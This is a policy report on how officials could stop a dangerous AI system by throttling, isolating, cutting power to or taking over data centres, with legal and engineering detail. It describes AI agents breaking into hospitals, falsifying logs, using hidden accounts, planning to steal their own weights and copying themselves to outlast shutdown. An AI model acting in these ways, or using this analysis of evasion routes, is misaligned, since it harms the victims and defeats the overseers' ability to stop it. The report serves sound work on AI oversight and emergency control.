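Throttling helps when the harm depends on a large total amount of computing. Suppose a training run has ten days left and officials want to test a saved copy of the model before the run finishes. Halving the run's computing capacity would give them about ten more days. Halving the capacity available to an attack that relied on trying billions of passwords would also halve its speed. But the limit has to apply to the specific job. If the order only reduced the site's electricity, the operator could pause other customers' work and let the training run finish on time.

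A limit on the whole site is more useful when nobody can tell which machines are running the dangerous job. It might slow the job while investigators search, but it would also slow everyone else's work. The measure is weak, but it is better than doing nothing when the only stronger option is to close a building that hospitals depend on.

Throttling a facility does little to stop an AI system that needs only one copy and a few minutes to do serious damage, for example by stealing an administrator's password or sending its own weights to another computer. Halving its speed would delay the damage by only minutes. The limit has to apply to the AI system itself. Officials could restrict it to one copy, which would use 64 accelerators and 128 kilowatts and leave other customers more than 99 per cent of the site. They could also withdraw its access to outside tools. If even one copy could cause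 a disaster, the limit should be zero copies, which makes the order a suspension.

A cloud provider is often the best party to enforce such a limit, because it can take machines away from a tenant whose monitoring has failed or is producing false records. But it can do this only for accounts it knows about. An order should therefore cap the total number of accelerators the named system can use across all sites and providers, and require each provider to confirm its share.

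### Limits built into the hardware

Some researchers want chips to enforce limits themselves, so that governments would not have to rely on operators' cooperation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent very large training runs. One co-author belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. The paper's proposals include tamper-proof ceilings on the number of calculations, licences that chips would need to operate, restrictions on where a model can run, and fixed groups of chips that could not be joined into a larger cluster.

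These mechanisms remain ideas, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some are not ready for use, particularly those that require hardware changes. Barnett and colleagues give their lowest readiness grade to chip-level monitoring and restriction, and to chips that report their own location. They give a middle grade to chips that can run finished models but cannot train new ones efficiently, because deploying them would take significant effort. They give their highest grade to the data-centre controls mentioned earlier, which include chip kill switches.

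Even a working hardware limit could fail to stop the emergency in the example. Chips confined to groups of 64 could not easily train a giant model together, but each group could still run a copy of an existing one. Chips designed only for serving models could do the same. Licences could restrict finished models too if the authorities could refuse to renew them, but a month-long licence would not stop an attack that took an hour. Accelerators already installed would lack any new feature unless their makers could add it through a software update that the owners could not remove.

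## Isolating a facility from outside networks

Isolating a data centre cuts its connections to outside networks but leaves its machines running. An AI system usually needs a network to harm another organisation, and an operator can cut a network link in seconds, so isolation can help even when the system acts too fast for throttling to work. Operators already voluntarily isolate individual computers after a break-in. The US has no law written specifically for ordering the isolation of a whole data centre because of a dangerous AI system, and the closest existing power dates from the Second World War.

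### How traffic gets in and out

The fibre-optic cables of a large data centre normally enter the building at different points, so that a single digging accident cannot cut them all. Some lead to transit providers, which charge a fee to carry traffic to the rest of the internet, and others to internet exchanges, where many networks hand traffic directly to one another. The largest operators add private links between their own sites. Engineers also keep a separate management network, known as out-of-band access, so that they can reach the equipment when the main network fails. In a colocation building, tenants may also buy their own connections.

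Private links make it harder to know which connections to cut. Facebook (2021) described a backbone of tens of thousands of miles of fibre connecting all its computing facilities. A user's request went first to a small facility nearby, which passed it over the backbone to a large data centre. If officials had told local carriers to disconnect the data centre, users' traffic could have kept arriving on Facebook's own cables.

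Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, and other networks use these announcements to work out a path. Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, explain that other networks cannot find one that stops announcing itself. An operator can therefore take a site off the internet by withdrawing its routes. But Cloudflare's *BGP zombies and excessive path hunting* (2025) describes withdrawn routes that stay stuck in other networks because of buggy software or slow processing. Withdrawing routes is therefore less certain than unplugging the cables, and someone outside has to check that the site is unreachable.

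### Four levels of isolation

| What loses its connection | Who can cut it | What stays connected |
|---|---|---|
| One tenant | Cloud provider, or landlord for a rented room | Every other tenant |
| One service | Developer or cloud provider | The tenant's other services |
| The site's public internet links | Site operator, or all its carriers | Private links to the operator's other sites, and the management network |
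| Every link | Site operator's staff, on the premises | Nothing outside the building |

The first two levels do the least harm to bystanders, but they work only if someone can identify the right tenant or service and the provider can separate it from the rest. Anthropic could not separate out its foreign users in June, and the government's order named no particular target, as Lawfare points out.

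AI companies are trying to make the narrow levels of isolation faster. According to Axios, they are experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources those agents need. OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face attack and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These measures are voluntary and depend on a complete list of connections and accounts, but Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents in tests have already used accounts their operators did not know about.

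The hardest choice at the broadest level of isolation is whether to disconnect the management network. Leaving it connected lets engineers investigate remotely, but an attacker or AI system that has taken over the operator's credentials could also use it to get in or out. If it is disconnected, people have to work inside the building.

### Isolation compared with a power cut

A server's working memory holds its running programs and the data they are using, all of which is lost when the power goes off. In an AI incident, investigators could use that memory to find out what the system was doing and which outside machines it had contacted. They can copy it if the site stays powered.

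A sudden power cut can also destroy customers' data. Meta's *Power Loss Siren* (2021) describes batteries in the company's server racks that last 90 seconds after the supply fails. The racks wait 45 seconds in case the supply returns or generators take over, then signal that power is about to fail, which leaves the software at most 45 seconds to protect itself. Engineers writing for @Scale, a technical conference, say the usual steps include switching to standby copies of databases and sending requests to other servers. Meta's *Lights out systems on validating instant power loss readiness* (2026) says the company could make its systems fully tolerant of instant power loss, but the cost might not be worthwhile, so its engineers had to decide which losses they must prevent.

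Isolation avoids this rush to save data, and it does not harm the hardware as long as the cooling keeps working. An operator that supervises its cooling from another city would need staff on site before the connection is cut. Isolation is also easier to reverse than a power cut, because nobody has to restart thousands of servers. This makes it easier to recover from a false alarm, but while the order lasts, a chatbot's users would lose the service just as they would in a power cut.

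The main weakness of isolation is that computing continues inside the facility. A training job with all its data on site could run for days without an outside connection. Isolation would stop an AI system from attacking outside systems, but it could still delete the logs that investigators want or scramble the records of other tenants in the facility. Staff would have to pause the suspect jobs soon after cutting the links, and copy the memory before stopping any of them completely.

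Services in the building that were unrelated to the emergency would also start to fail, even though their servers still worked. Many programs rely on an outside company to confirm who a user is, and payments need approval from a bank. Some failures would be gradual. The Verge reported that when Facebook lost its network in 2021, employees already logged in to tools such as Google Docs and Zoom could keep using them, but anyone who had to log in with a work email address could not.

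### Facebook's accidental isolation

Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 is the best-documented case of a large operator cutting off its own data centres. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the available capacity of Facebook's backbone network took down every connection in it. Facebook had an audit tool to block such mistakes, but a bug in the tool let the command through.

A second failure followed. Facebook's smaller facilities ran its servers for the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. Facebook had set these servers to withdraw their BGP routes if they lost contact with the data centres, since that normally meant a local fault. This time they all lost contact at once and withdrew their routes, so the rest of the internet could no longer find them, although they were still working.

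Martinho and Strickx, watching from outside Facebook's network, saw a burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC. The name facebook.com stopped working at about 15:50 and returned at 21:20. Good Morning America's *What to know about Facebook's massive outage* reports that the company's services had more than 3.5 billion active users. Apps and people kept retrying, so other companies' DNS servers around the world received 30 times as many queries as usual.

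Herrin (2021), in *DNS pulling BGP routes?*, a post on a network engineers' mailing list, argues that the withdrawn routes often blamed for the whole outage made no difference, because Facebook's service had already failed when the data centres lost contact with one another. He adds that the company's internal DNS also stopped answering once each site was isolated. Facebook's account supports his order of events, but the company also says the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools its engineers would have used for repairs. An official who wanted to isolate one site should therefore expect the private links to matter at least as much as the public ones.

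Facebook's engineers could not connect remotely because the outage had disabled both their normal access and the out-of-band network. The company sent people to the data centres, but its own security delayed them because the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment was chosen to be difficult to modify even with physical access. An expert quoted in Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage* speculated that door badges had also failed because they relied on a database that nobody could reach, though Facebook did not confirm this. Facebook considered slower recovery from a rare accident acceptable in exchange for better everyday security.

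Restoring the connection was also risky. With no user requests to answer, individual data centres were using tens of megawatts less electricity. Facebook feared that turning everything back on at once would cause a surge of traffic and new crashes, and that the sudden rise in power use could endanger "everything from electrical systems to caches" (fast stores of recently used data that reduce the load on the main databases). Engineers raised the load gradually, helped by earlier "storm" drills in which they had taken a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. They had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone, but the services returned without another systemwide failure.

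Some of the difficulties Facebook faced would be less severe if only one site were isolated. Facebook lost all its data centres at once, while an operator that isolated one would probably still have working tools and staff accounts elsewhere. The case is more directly relevant to electricity use, because a site that serves users may draw much less power once they cannot reach it, even with its servers still on. A site training a model might draw as much as before.

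### Why a compulsory order needs many recipients

No central office can disconnect a building from the internet. Networks connect through private contracts, and each carrier controls only its own links. If the site's operator cooperates, officials need only one order, because its staff can unplug everything where the cables enter. Forcing a disconnection is more complicated if the operator refuses or cannot be reached.

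Suppose a site has eight outside connections, each with a different company. If each company independently has a 95 per cent chance of cutting its link within an hour, the chance that all eight do so is about 66 per cent (0.95⁸). One missed link may keep the site connected. The official also needs to know that there are eight connections, which neither the British register nor PJM's would show.

These companies would want to know whether the order was lawful and whether a customer could sue them for obeying it. The emergency power that Perez proposes could settle the first question in advance. Until Congress enacts such a power, an American official would probably look to section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934.

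### What section 706 covers

The section, printed as section 606 in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, gives the President three main powers over communications. All three are law.

| Power | When the President can use it | Possible use against a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Order carriers to give priority to essential communications | During a war | None, since it favours some traffic and disconnects nobody |
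| Close radio stations or take control of them | War, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency | Satellite, microwave and mobile links |
| Close facilities for wire communication, remove their equipment or take control of them | War or threat of war involving the United States | Probably cable links, less clearly the servers |

JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the President's powers as available in "wartime" or a "national emergency". The difference matters for a data centre because, in a national emergency short of war, the President could close the site's satellite link but would have no power under this section over the fibre that carries nearly all its traffic.

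The difference has historical causes. According to a U.S. Congress report, the President had authority over both wire and radio systems in the First World War, but it had since lapsed. A Justice Department memorandum of June 1941 described the Act's emergency power as covering radio stations and dealt with cables separately. Congress added the wire powers in January 1942, the month after the United States entered the Second World War.

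A foreign state's cyber attack might amount to a threat of war, but the escape of OpenAI's agents in July almost certainly did not, because an American company had been testing its own models. The section also does not mention data centres or the internet. A carrier's cable station fits the phrase "facility or station for wire communication" much better than a data centre does, and a company could challenge an order that treated the two alike.

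The section has practical weaknesses too. It protects carriers from liability when they obey an order to give priority, but not when they obey an order to close facilities. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of at most $5,000, far less than the daily fines in the AI Kill Switch Act, unless it intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Individuals can go to prison for up to a year, which may be the stronger threat. The government must pay owners when it uses or controls their facilities, but the section does not provide compensation when the government closes them. A closure can last until six months after the war or threat ends, unless Congress sets an earlier date.

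The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania calls Section 706 of the Communications Act "little used and largely forgotten". An executive order delegates most of the section's powers to the director of the White House science and technology office once the President has made the required proclamation. FEMA's *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications* presents the section as a basis for emergency alerts and for the President's access to commercial networks. Those uses require networks to keep working, so they would give officials little practice in cutting off a site.

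Some senators wanted a more precise power. FCW's *Bill would give president power to disconnect private networks* (2009) describes a proposal, opposed by internet companies, to let the President disconnect certain private networks compromised by a cyber attack. In a 2010 statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Senator Joseph Lieberman said the President could arguably already shut down much of the country's communications under section 706. His bill would have allowed action against individual systems and required the least disruptive step that would protect them, but critics still called it an internet kill switch. The Congressional Record (2011) shows that by February 2011 a revised bill expressly barred the President from using section 706 to shut down the internet. Congress passed none of these bills, so the President lacks the narrower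 power, and section 706 still has no explicit ban on shutting down the internet.

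## Cutting the electricity, and why an AI system might keep running

If officials cannot cut a data centre's network links, they might try to cut its electricity. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, thinks that stopping an AI system in a single building could be "trivially easy", according to the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could currently cut power to an escaped AI system quickly and lawfully. These views are compatible, because Vermeer is describing what someone with physical access could do, while Colgan and colleagues are asking who has the legal authority to order it. Congress has passed no law specifically for cutting off a data centre because of what its computers are doing.

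### A dangerous system in a rented room

Colgan and colleagues leave aside the worst emergencies, in which officials might disregard legal obstacles. They concentrate on cases where a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware but no developer can shut the software down. Their example is a mid-sized firm that retrains a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre.

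Over several weeks, the firm's AI agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It then starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders. The firm does nothing because the falsified logs look normal.

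The landlord could still cut the power to the firm's racks. But it would have to trust an official over a paying customer who sees nothing wrong, and the customer might sue if the official was mistaken. If no company acts voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown. They consider cutting the grid supply a weak backstop at best.

A court order would protect the landlord, and judges can act within a day in urgent cases. But they would need evidence from the victims' records that hundreds of break-ins came from one tenant's machines. The hypothetical is built so that every gentler measure fails, and it is not evidence of how often they would all fail in practice.

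The paper identifies five ways a power shutdown could fail, including difficulty finding where the agent is running, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, thinks it is still unclear who would decide, what a kill switch would shut off, and when using it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names a decision-maker but provides for no orders to landlords or utilities, so Colgan and colleagues' criticism applies to the bill more than Frazier's does.

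### Could officials lawfully order a disconnection?

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the basis of the backup-generator orders, is poorly suited to cutting off a data centre's electricity. It does not expressly mention a customer's consumption, and a federal appeals court has confined it to grid risks that call for an immediate response, which do not include an AI agent extorting money from hospitals.

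The agent in the hypothetical has also broken into utilities, which gives officials a better argument. If the agent began to interfere with the utilities' equipment, the Department of Energy could claim that the grid faced an immediate threat that disconnecting the agent's machines would remove. No court has tested that argument. PJM's June request showed that the authority to disconnect a site is unclear even in an ordinary shortage.

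State powers have similar limits. The Texas curtailment law covers power shortages, not misuse of computers. A governor might turn to general emergency powers, which differ from state to state. A utility ordered to disconnect a customer worth millions of dollars a month would probably consult its lawyers first.

However, a power company that received an urgent request from federal investigators might cooperate first and argue later, as Anthropic did in June. Colgan and colleagues' claim is therefore strongest as a warning about what officials can count on, and does not show that an attempt to cut the power would fail.

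### What keeps the machines running

If the utility opened its switch, the site's own equipment would respond automatically, as it is designed to do.

| Power source | How long it lasts | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Minutes | They run down unless another source takes over |
| Diesel generators | Often days, depending on stored fuel and load | Someone switches them off, or fuel runs out and no more arrives |
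| Permanent gas plant | As long as gas arrives and the equipment works | Someone switches it off or closes the gas supply |

Once the generators have taken over from the batteries, the limit is fuel. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 37 per cent of it into electricity, so each kilowatt-hour takes about 0.27 litres. A site that draws 100 megawatts then burns

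*100,000 kW × 0.27 litres per kWh = 27,000 litres an hour*,

or about 1.3 million litres in 48 hours. If a road tanker carries 30,000 litres, the site needs about 22 deliveries a day to keep going once its tanks are empty. Police could stop the tankers at the gate, if they had legal grounds, but the fuel already on site would still have to run out.

The fuel could last much longer than 48 hours if the site used less power. At 10 megawatts, the same 1.3 million litres would last 20 days. Ten megawatts is enough to run almost 80 copies of a large model, assuming, as earlier, 64 accelerators per copy and 2 kilowatts per accelerator. An operator who shut down everyone else's work to help could therefore keep the dangerous system running for longer.

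Backup power has kept data centres running through real outages. After a fire at a substation in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025, data centres that depended on it used backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's newsletter article *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, which cites Virginia's environment department. Colgan and colleagues cite two other recent events in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection.

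To stop the computing quickly, somebody has to open the switches between the on-site supply and the servers. This is usually a job for site staff, or for police accompanied by an electrician who knows the building. If staff disable the generators before the utility cuts the grid supply, the batteries will run down within minutes of the cut. If the utility acts alone, the generators start and the official has gained very little. A disconnection order should therefore name the site operator as well as the utility, though the operator may have already refused to act.

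### Campuses with their own power stations

Losing grid power would barely affect some new campuses. According to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*, the research firm Cleanview found plans for 59 data centres, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, to generate their own power from sources such as gas turbines, generators and fuel cells. Many of them would also use the grid. Occam Edge counts 12 projects, with an announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts, where on-site power is the main supply.

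Companies build on-site power plants to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines. It also cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that, if the industry kept expanding at its current rate without drawing more from the grid, up to 58 per cent of data centres' power demand would have to come from other sources.

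At such a site, the equivalent of the utility's switch is a valve on the gas pipeline. The emergency electricity orders that grid operators obtained in 2026 were written to secure supply during shortages, so they would be little help to an official who wanted the valve closed. Closing the valve might not shut the site down either. When a fault knocked out the turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia for 24 hours, the site switched to diesel generators and kept running.

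Many of these plans may never be built. New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Oracle's 2.5-gigawatt Project Jupiter campus, which could delay the project by years. The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that he expects much of the announced off-grid capacity will not be built. Off-grid operation can also be temporary. Elon Musk's xAI started its Colossus 1 site on mobile gas turbines and later connected it to the grid.

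On-site power also breaks down. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, a project for OpenAI, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. An official could not rely on a breakdown happening when one is needed, but a campus with its own plant is not necessarily harder to stop than one with a good grid connection and full diesel tanks. The main difference is that the utility cannot help to stop it.

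### Finding the right machines

Before anyone can cut the power, investigators have to find the building. They would normally start from a victim's records, which show the network address an attack came from. The address identifies the company that controls it, often a cloud provider, whose account records identify a customer. The provider's scheduling software shows which machines that customer is using. Each step may involve a different company and a separate legal request, and the trail may lead first to another victim's computer.

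The verified billing account in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical would help investigators here, because it connects the machines to a real firm. Without such a link, they would have a very large number of sites to search. *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (Connecticut Public, 2026) cites one count of 1,163 data centres operating in the United States in 2025 and 578 more under construction. The registers described earlier could help officials contact a site once they had identified it, but would not show which site the agent was using.

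Electricity use would not narrow the search much, because one copy of the large model assumed earlier would fit on eight servers with eight accelerators each, and almost any commercial data centre could house those.

An AI agent combines a model with a program that directs it, called a harness. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida quoted in the Arizona Daily Star article, compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. The harness can be very short and run on an ordinary computer far from the model. If one company withdraws its model, the harness may be able to use another company's instead. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that an agent stops.

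That sets the standard too high for most emergencies. A harness can do little without a capable model, and only a few companies serve the most capable ones. If investigators told those companies what to look for, the companies could close the relevant accounts. This would not work if the harness used a model running on private hardware, but it would stop more copies than cutting power to the building where investigators found the first one.

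Copies abroad are harder to shut down. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that some AI systems run on computing power outside US jurisdiction (NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*). An American cloud company can close an account at its foreign sites, but a foreign company may have no duty to obey an American order. Officials would then need help from the other government, which might doubt the evidence or want to keep the system running.

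Time decides whether a power cut can work at all. It succeeds only if

Cutting the electricity can stop an AI system only if detecting it, locating it, obtaining an order and waiting for the backup power to run out take less time in total than the system needs to establish itself elsewhere.

OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If locating a system took four days, getting a court order took one and the generators' diesel lasted two, the system would have a week after its discovery to copy itself. A prearranged legal procedure might save most of a day, and an operator willing to switch off the generators would save two days. Better records of which customer is using which machines could save more than either by shortening the search.

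### Training spread across many sites

Cutting power works better for stopping training than for stopping serving, because a large training run needs thousands of accelerators for weeks. This advantage depends on the accelerators being in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of spreading out a run that policy discussions often confuse.

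In distributed training, one organisation coordinates machines in several data centres. Each group of machines trains a copy of the model on part of the data, and the groups regularly combine their results. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 this way, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity at one site. Newer methods can reduce the communication needed between groups by up to a factor of 500, which makes it practical to place them farther apart. Cutting the power to one site might only slow such a run, but a single order to the coordinating company could stop all of it.

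Decentralised training has no company in charge that an official could order to stop. Volunteers or businesses contribute machines, and in a fully decentralised version they would coordinate directly with one another. The work would continue even if some machines were lost. Kryś and colleagues describe this as a threat to "shutdownability", the ability to turn a system off.

No project had achieved full decentralisation when Kryś and colleagues wrote. Start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on machines on different continents, but these models performed worse than conventional ones of similar size. Better communication methods do not reduce the total computing a model needs. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead, partly because they can adopt any useful technique themselves. Even a model whose weights are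 public needs specialised hardware to run at scale, and most of that hardware is in large clusters. For the most powerful systems, then, the data centre remains a useful place to intervene, though officials may have to act at several sites at once.

### The case for an international off switch

Despite these limits, Toner argues that overrides at different layers could contain some problems, though no single switch could contain them all. California has taken a small step in this direction. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that sets up an expert panel and directs it to consider a kill switch for advanced AI. The order does not give anyone the power to stop a system.

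Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go much further, proposing that governments build the ability to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. Barnett and colleagues divide this into three capacities: restricting training, restricting the running of finished models, and restricting the further training that can give them new abilities. If a dangerous model already exists, controls on its original training come too late.

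In a plan that Barnett and colleagues call "Last-minute Wake-up", world leaders act only after AI has done substantial harm. Governments first respond to the emergency, then monitor AI chips around the world and either shut them off or allow only workloads that inspectors can verify. Governments would need to know where the chips are, which would be easier if owners had already moved them into a small number of registered data centres. Barnett and colleagues think that moving them would take significant effort. Governments would also have to keep model weights secure and limit the public release of dangerous models, because they cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

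The plan depends on other countries joining. If the United States shut off its chips while China kept training, AI development would continue with a different leader. Each government would want proof that the others had complied, so Barnett and colleagues also consider a moratorium on making advanced AI chips. The necessary factories are few, expensive and fragile, and rivals could check that they had closed. As a last resort, one country might even impose a moratorium alone. A moratorium would not, however, switch off chips already in use.

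In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed pausing the training of frontier models for about ten years. To enforce the pause, factories would replace today's AI chips with "inference-only" ones, which can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and one of the proposers, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such chips could also accept only approved models. If that worked, the retrained agent in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical might not run on the new chips, but it would still run on the training-capable chips already in data centres.

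Both proposals are still only ideas, and most of the plans that Barnett and colleagues assessed rely on technology that has no working prototype yet. Nautilus reports that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Removing these obstacles would take years, which is the best argument for starting before an emergency. Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, reaches a similar conclusion in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop when it matters more.

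### Ineffective, harmful or both?

Some of the people most worried about AI doubt that anyone could simply unplug it. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of MIRI's leaders, argues that companies are reluctant to switch off their sources of revenue. According to the page, when developers saw models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that shutting down servers or data centres faster may be "a minor palliative" if AI systems gain power rapidly.

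This is consistent with the institute's support for an off switch. Its researchers want governments to prevent a dangerous system from being built because they doubt anyone could reliably stop one afterwards. The objection about revenue suggests that officials should not leave the decision to shut a system down to the company that earns money from it.

The Indian Express reports that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical, because AI systems run across many data centres worldwide that have backup power. This is a strong objection to relying on one switch for a widely used model, but it applies much less to the single tenant in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical, whose machines may all be in one room.

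One objection to a shutdown power is that it would concentrate control over AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger because he expects AI to control what information people see (TVW, *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). Putting the world's AI chips in a few registered data centres would create the kind of concentration he fears. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would significantly expand international government authority, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would be more intrusive.

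The disagreement depends largely on how likely people think a catastrophe is. MIRI's Aaron Scher told TVW that in one survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone if development continues was about 10 per cent. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. LeCun thinks such fears are overblown. These are judgements rather than measurements, and somebody who puts the risk far below 10 per cent could reasonably reject a worldwide halt. They might still want the power to disconnect one tenant that was attacking hospitals, since that power would do little to centralise control of AI.

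The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and claims that a compulsory switch would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. A switch that officials can trigger remotely does create a real danger of this kind, because an attacker or an AI system that gained control of it could stop many data centres at once, including those running the defenders' own software. A switch that works only by hand, inside the building, would be much harder to misuse on that scale, but officials would again depend on an operator who might refuse to let them in.

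## Taking temporary control or ownership of a facility

If an operator refuses to stop a dangerous system, or goes bankrupt and stops paying its engineers, officials may want somebody else to run the site. The British government took ownership of a steel company in July 2026 after 15 months of lesser intervention, and the Dutch government intervened in a chip maker in 2025. Neither Britain nor the United States has a law specifically for taking over a data centre, so officials would have to draw on general emergency statutes and examples from other industries.

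Both governments acted to keep a business producing. A takeover could also keep an insolvent data centre running when hospitals depend on it. In an AI emergency, officials would mainly want to stop one computing job, and a takeover would help only if it let them do something they could not do by ordering the operator to act.

### Four instruments

A state can take temporary control of a data centre by giving the owner binding directions, putting an administrator in charge, or requisitioning the use of the site. In all three cases the owner keeps the property. The state can also nationalise the data centre by transferring ownership to itself, which is temporary only if the state later sells it. The table shows the usual arrangements, though a statute can change any of them.

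| | Directions | Administrator | Requisition of use | Transfer of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the site | The owner's managers, under orders | Someone a court or minister appoints | Officials or their contractor | Managers the state appoints |
| Who pays | The owner, unless the state compensates it | The company, while it has money | The state pays for the use | The state covers losses and often compensates the former owner |
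| Who is liable | The owner, unless the law protects those who obey | Mainly the company | Mainly the state | The state-owned business |
| How it ends | The minister revokes the directions | The court or minister ends the appointment | The owner gets the site back | Sale, closure or lasting public ownership |
| Closest example | Britain's 2025 steel law | Nexperia since October 2025 | Section 706 of the US Communications Act | British Steel, July 2026 |

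Liability could determine whether a data centre's staff cooperate, because a provider that expects a tenant to sue it over a mistaken order has a reason to delay complying.

### British Steel: from directions to ownership

In April 2025, the Chinese company Jingye owned British Steel, and the blast furnaces at its Scunthorpe works were at risk of closing. The UK Parliament returned from its Easter recess to pass an emergency law, the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*. The Act lets a minister give directions to a steel company if equipment in England has gone out of use, or may do so, and the minister thinks keeping it in use is in the public interest. The directions can require the company to hire people, appoint officers, make payments or refrain from insolvency proceedings.

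If the company disobeys, or the minister thinks it might, the minister can do anything that the company could do to keep the equipment in safe use. Officials can enter by force, take management decisions and pay wages. The law normally treats the minister's acts as the company's own. The government can recover its expenses from the company or from another company in the same group. Nobody can sue a person for obeying a direction. The minister may pay compensation for losses but does not have to.

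This gives the state almost complete control without a purchase. American Legal Blogger's *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize public interest directions* (2025) points out that the Act did not nationalise British Steel or provide a power to buy it. The Act has no expiry date. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* criticises ministers' broad discretion and the lack of parliamentary scrutiny over how they use it. Parliament passed the bill without amendment.

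A similar law for data centres would work well in a bankruptcy. A minister could make an insolvent landlord keep the cooling on and pay the night staff while tenants moved their work elsewhere. The law would be less suited to dealing with a dangerous AI system, because every direction under the steel Act must serve the "continued and safe use" of the equipment. A minister could argue that safe use of a data centre required stopping one job, but an order to shut the whole site would be hard to reconcile with continued use.

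The intervention at Scunthorpe kept the furnaces running, but Defence Online reports that long negotiations with Jingye failed. Parliament then passed a second law, the *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026*, which lets ministers transfer a steel company's shares or its property, rights and liabilities. It received Royal Assent on 15 July, and British Steel entered public ownership the next day, according to Railway PRO's *British Steel enters public ownership to safeguard UK steel industry*. Ministers appear to have taken the company's property rather than its shares, since the instrument listed in UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 Work packageable things* is a set of property transfer regulations.

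A government that takes over a data centre by buying the company's shares gets the whole company, including its debts and its contracts with customers. If it uses a property transfer instead, it can choose what to take, but it has to include every contract the site needs, such as those for fuel, software and network links.

Costs continued after the transfer. Jingye is reportedly seeking compensation, and ministers are preparing to pay for running the business, according to Eastern Eye's *Why the UK nationalised British Steel and what it means*. During the bill's passage, MPs voted 251 to 145 against a clause that would have required the minister to tell Parliament about contingent liabilities, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*. They also debated compensation, a duty to look for a private buyer and the effect on foreign investment.

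The British Steel case suggests that government directions work best as a stopgap. They can keep a site open for months against the owner's wishes, but the state still has to replace the owner or reach an agreement with it.

### Nexperia: authority that stopped at the border

Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics, belongs to the Chinese group Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. The Dutch government said in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) that the company's chief executive had improperly transferred assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. The government feared that Europe might be unable to obtain the chips in an emergency.

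The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the order as a one-year freeze on changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff. The order did not put officials in charge of the factories. The minister could, however, block or reverse harmful company decisions while normal production continued, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

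A freeze of this kind would be a useful first step at a data centre whose owner was about to move accelerators or model weights abroad, or to dismiss the engineers who understand the site. It would preserve what officials might need later, with little disruption to customers. But the power to veto decisions would not help if the owner did nothing while a dangerous system kept running.

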